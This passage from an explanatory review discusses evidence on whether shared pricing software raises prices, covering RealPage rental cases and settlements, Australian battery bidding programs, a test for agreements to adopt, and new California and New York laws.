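Doane and colleagues also argue that sharing occupancy data can make landlords compete harder, since each would cut its rent whenever it saw its rivals had empty apartments. Better forecasts could also lower rents by giving landlords less reason to hold apartments back for a tenant who might pay more. Both effects are plausible, and the second fits the lower rents and higher occupancy during the recession. But they come from a theoretical model and would not by themselves explain why users had higher rents and more vacancies where more neighbours used the same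 program.

The effects of pooled information on rents remain hard to distinguish from those of collusion. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026) proposes working out which costs could explain the observed rents if landlords were competing, whatever information they had about the market. If only implausible costs could explain the rents, that would be evidence of collusion sustained by the threat of future punishment.

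### Batteries that bid through the same program

Australia's electricity market offers a closer look at what the software does. Large batteries there store electricity when it is cheap and sell it when prices are high. Most owners leave the bidding to software, and two programs, Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic, control two-thirds of the battery capacity whose vendor is known. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026) matched batteries to vendors and examined their bids, which are public and can change every five minutes.

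The market's clearing rules are also known, so Eschenbaum could calculate the price a different bid would have produced. The test covers battery electricity that went unsold because it was offered above the market price. If offering it at the market price would have earned the owner more, even after counting the value of keeping the energy for later, an owner interested only in its own profit should have sold it.

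During the evening peak, batteries did not sell more, even when it would have been profitable, if doing so would have reduced the profits of other firms' batteries that used the same program. The batteries using that program behaved almost as if one company owned them all. Eschenbaum repeated the analysis with 500 comparison groups of batteries that used other vendors' software, and none explained the bids as well as the group that shared the program. The estimated cost to consumers is $5.5 million a year.

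This happened only when one vendor controlled more than about 30 per cent of the battery capacity bidding close to the market price. Below that share, Eschenbaum found no sign of bids that protected other batteries' profits, even though the test could have detected them. A vendor that had told its software to maximise all its clients' profits would presumably have produced the effect at lower shares too. The bids show in unusual detail what the software did, but why it did so is still unclear.

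### A test for an agreement to adopt

Competitors can use the same program without having agreed to do so. Harrington's test for such an agreement starts from what a vendor has to offer each customer.

In a city with hundreds of landlords, if one landlord refused to buy the software, the rents it recommends to the others would hardly change. If the software raised all its users' rents above the competitive level, a landlord who didn't use it could fill its building by charging less. Landlords who decide separately would therefore have little reason to pay for software that does this, and a vendor would do better to sell a program that helps each client compete. Landlords who have agreed to adopt together want higher rents, and can raise them further as more competitors join. If there is an agreement, adopters' prices should therefore rise as more landlords adopt, and should be higher on average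 than non-adopters' prices.

The rental data match the first of these signs, since users charged more where more of their neighbours had the same program. They match the second only in part, because users charged more than non-users in the recovery but less in the recession. A court applying the test would have to allow for the economic cycle and for differences in costs. It would also need data on firms without the software, which may be scarce in a market where nearly every firm has adopted it.

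### The RealPage cases

Tenants began suing RealPage and its clients in October 2022, and the federal courts later combined their cases in Tennessee. The Justice Department filed its own suit in August 2024 and added six large landlords as defendants in January 2025. It accused RealPage of reducing competition among landlords and of monopolising the market for rent-setting software.

RealPage agreed to a proposed settlement with the department in November 2025. According to Calder-Wang and Kim's slides, RealPage must stop using competitors' non-public data when its software recommends rents, remove features that limit rent decreases, and keep discussions based on such data out of its user meetings. Doane and colleagues add that RealPage may use only data that are at least twelve months old. RealPage paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing.

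In the tenants' case, a federal court has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, as Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. The defendants who settled deny wrongdoing, and the court did not decide who was right, according to Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the official settlement website. Some landlords have also settled with state and local governments. LivCor, a Blackstone subsidiary, agreed to pay nine states $7 million, according to Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*.

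The settlements leave the main legal question open. American courts condemn ordinary price-fixing without asking whether it harmed anyone. *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026) explains that the Tennessee court instead chose the "rule of reason" for RealPage, under which a court weighs a practice's effects on competition. The court noted that the landlords had joined at different times, had not communicated directly, had not handed over all their pricing decisions and had no means of enforcing the alleged scheme.

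### State laws on shared algorithms

McQuade (2025) argues that existing antitrust law does not adequately address arrangements like RealPage's and that legislatures need to act. Two large states have done so. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, applies to all industries. It prohibits firms from using or distributing a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and from coercing others into adopting the prices such an algorithm recommends. A common pricing algorithm is one that two or more firms use and that relies on competitors' data.

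New York's law covers only rental housing and restricts landlords' use of software that collects data from several landlords and recommends rents. Doane and colleagues report that RealPage is challenging the law on constitutional grounds.

Neither law targets two firms whose separate programs learn to keep prices high, because the firms share no algorithm. Two petrol stations that bought the same program might be using a common pricing algorithm under California's definition, but they would break the law only if they had conspired or been coerced.

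### From higher prices to learned strategies

The German study comes closest to finding a learned punishment in a real market. Where both stations in a market had adopted pricing software, each became quicker to follow the other's price cuts, and margins began to rise at about the same time. But an engineer could produce the same response by writing a fixed rule that matches every cut immediately, and the Swedish data show that fixed rules are common in this industry. The field studies give good evidence that pricing software has raised prices or margins in particular markets, but none has yet shown that a program learned to punish price cuts.

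An authority with access to the software could run the kind of simulated test that Sethi proposes and that Clark and Ershov also suggest. Calder-Wang and Kim, who had no access to the rental algorithms, suggest that tests like theirs could help authorities decide which programs to investigate.
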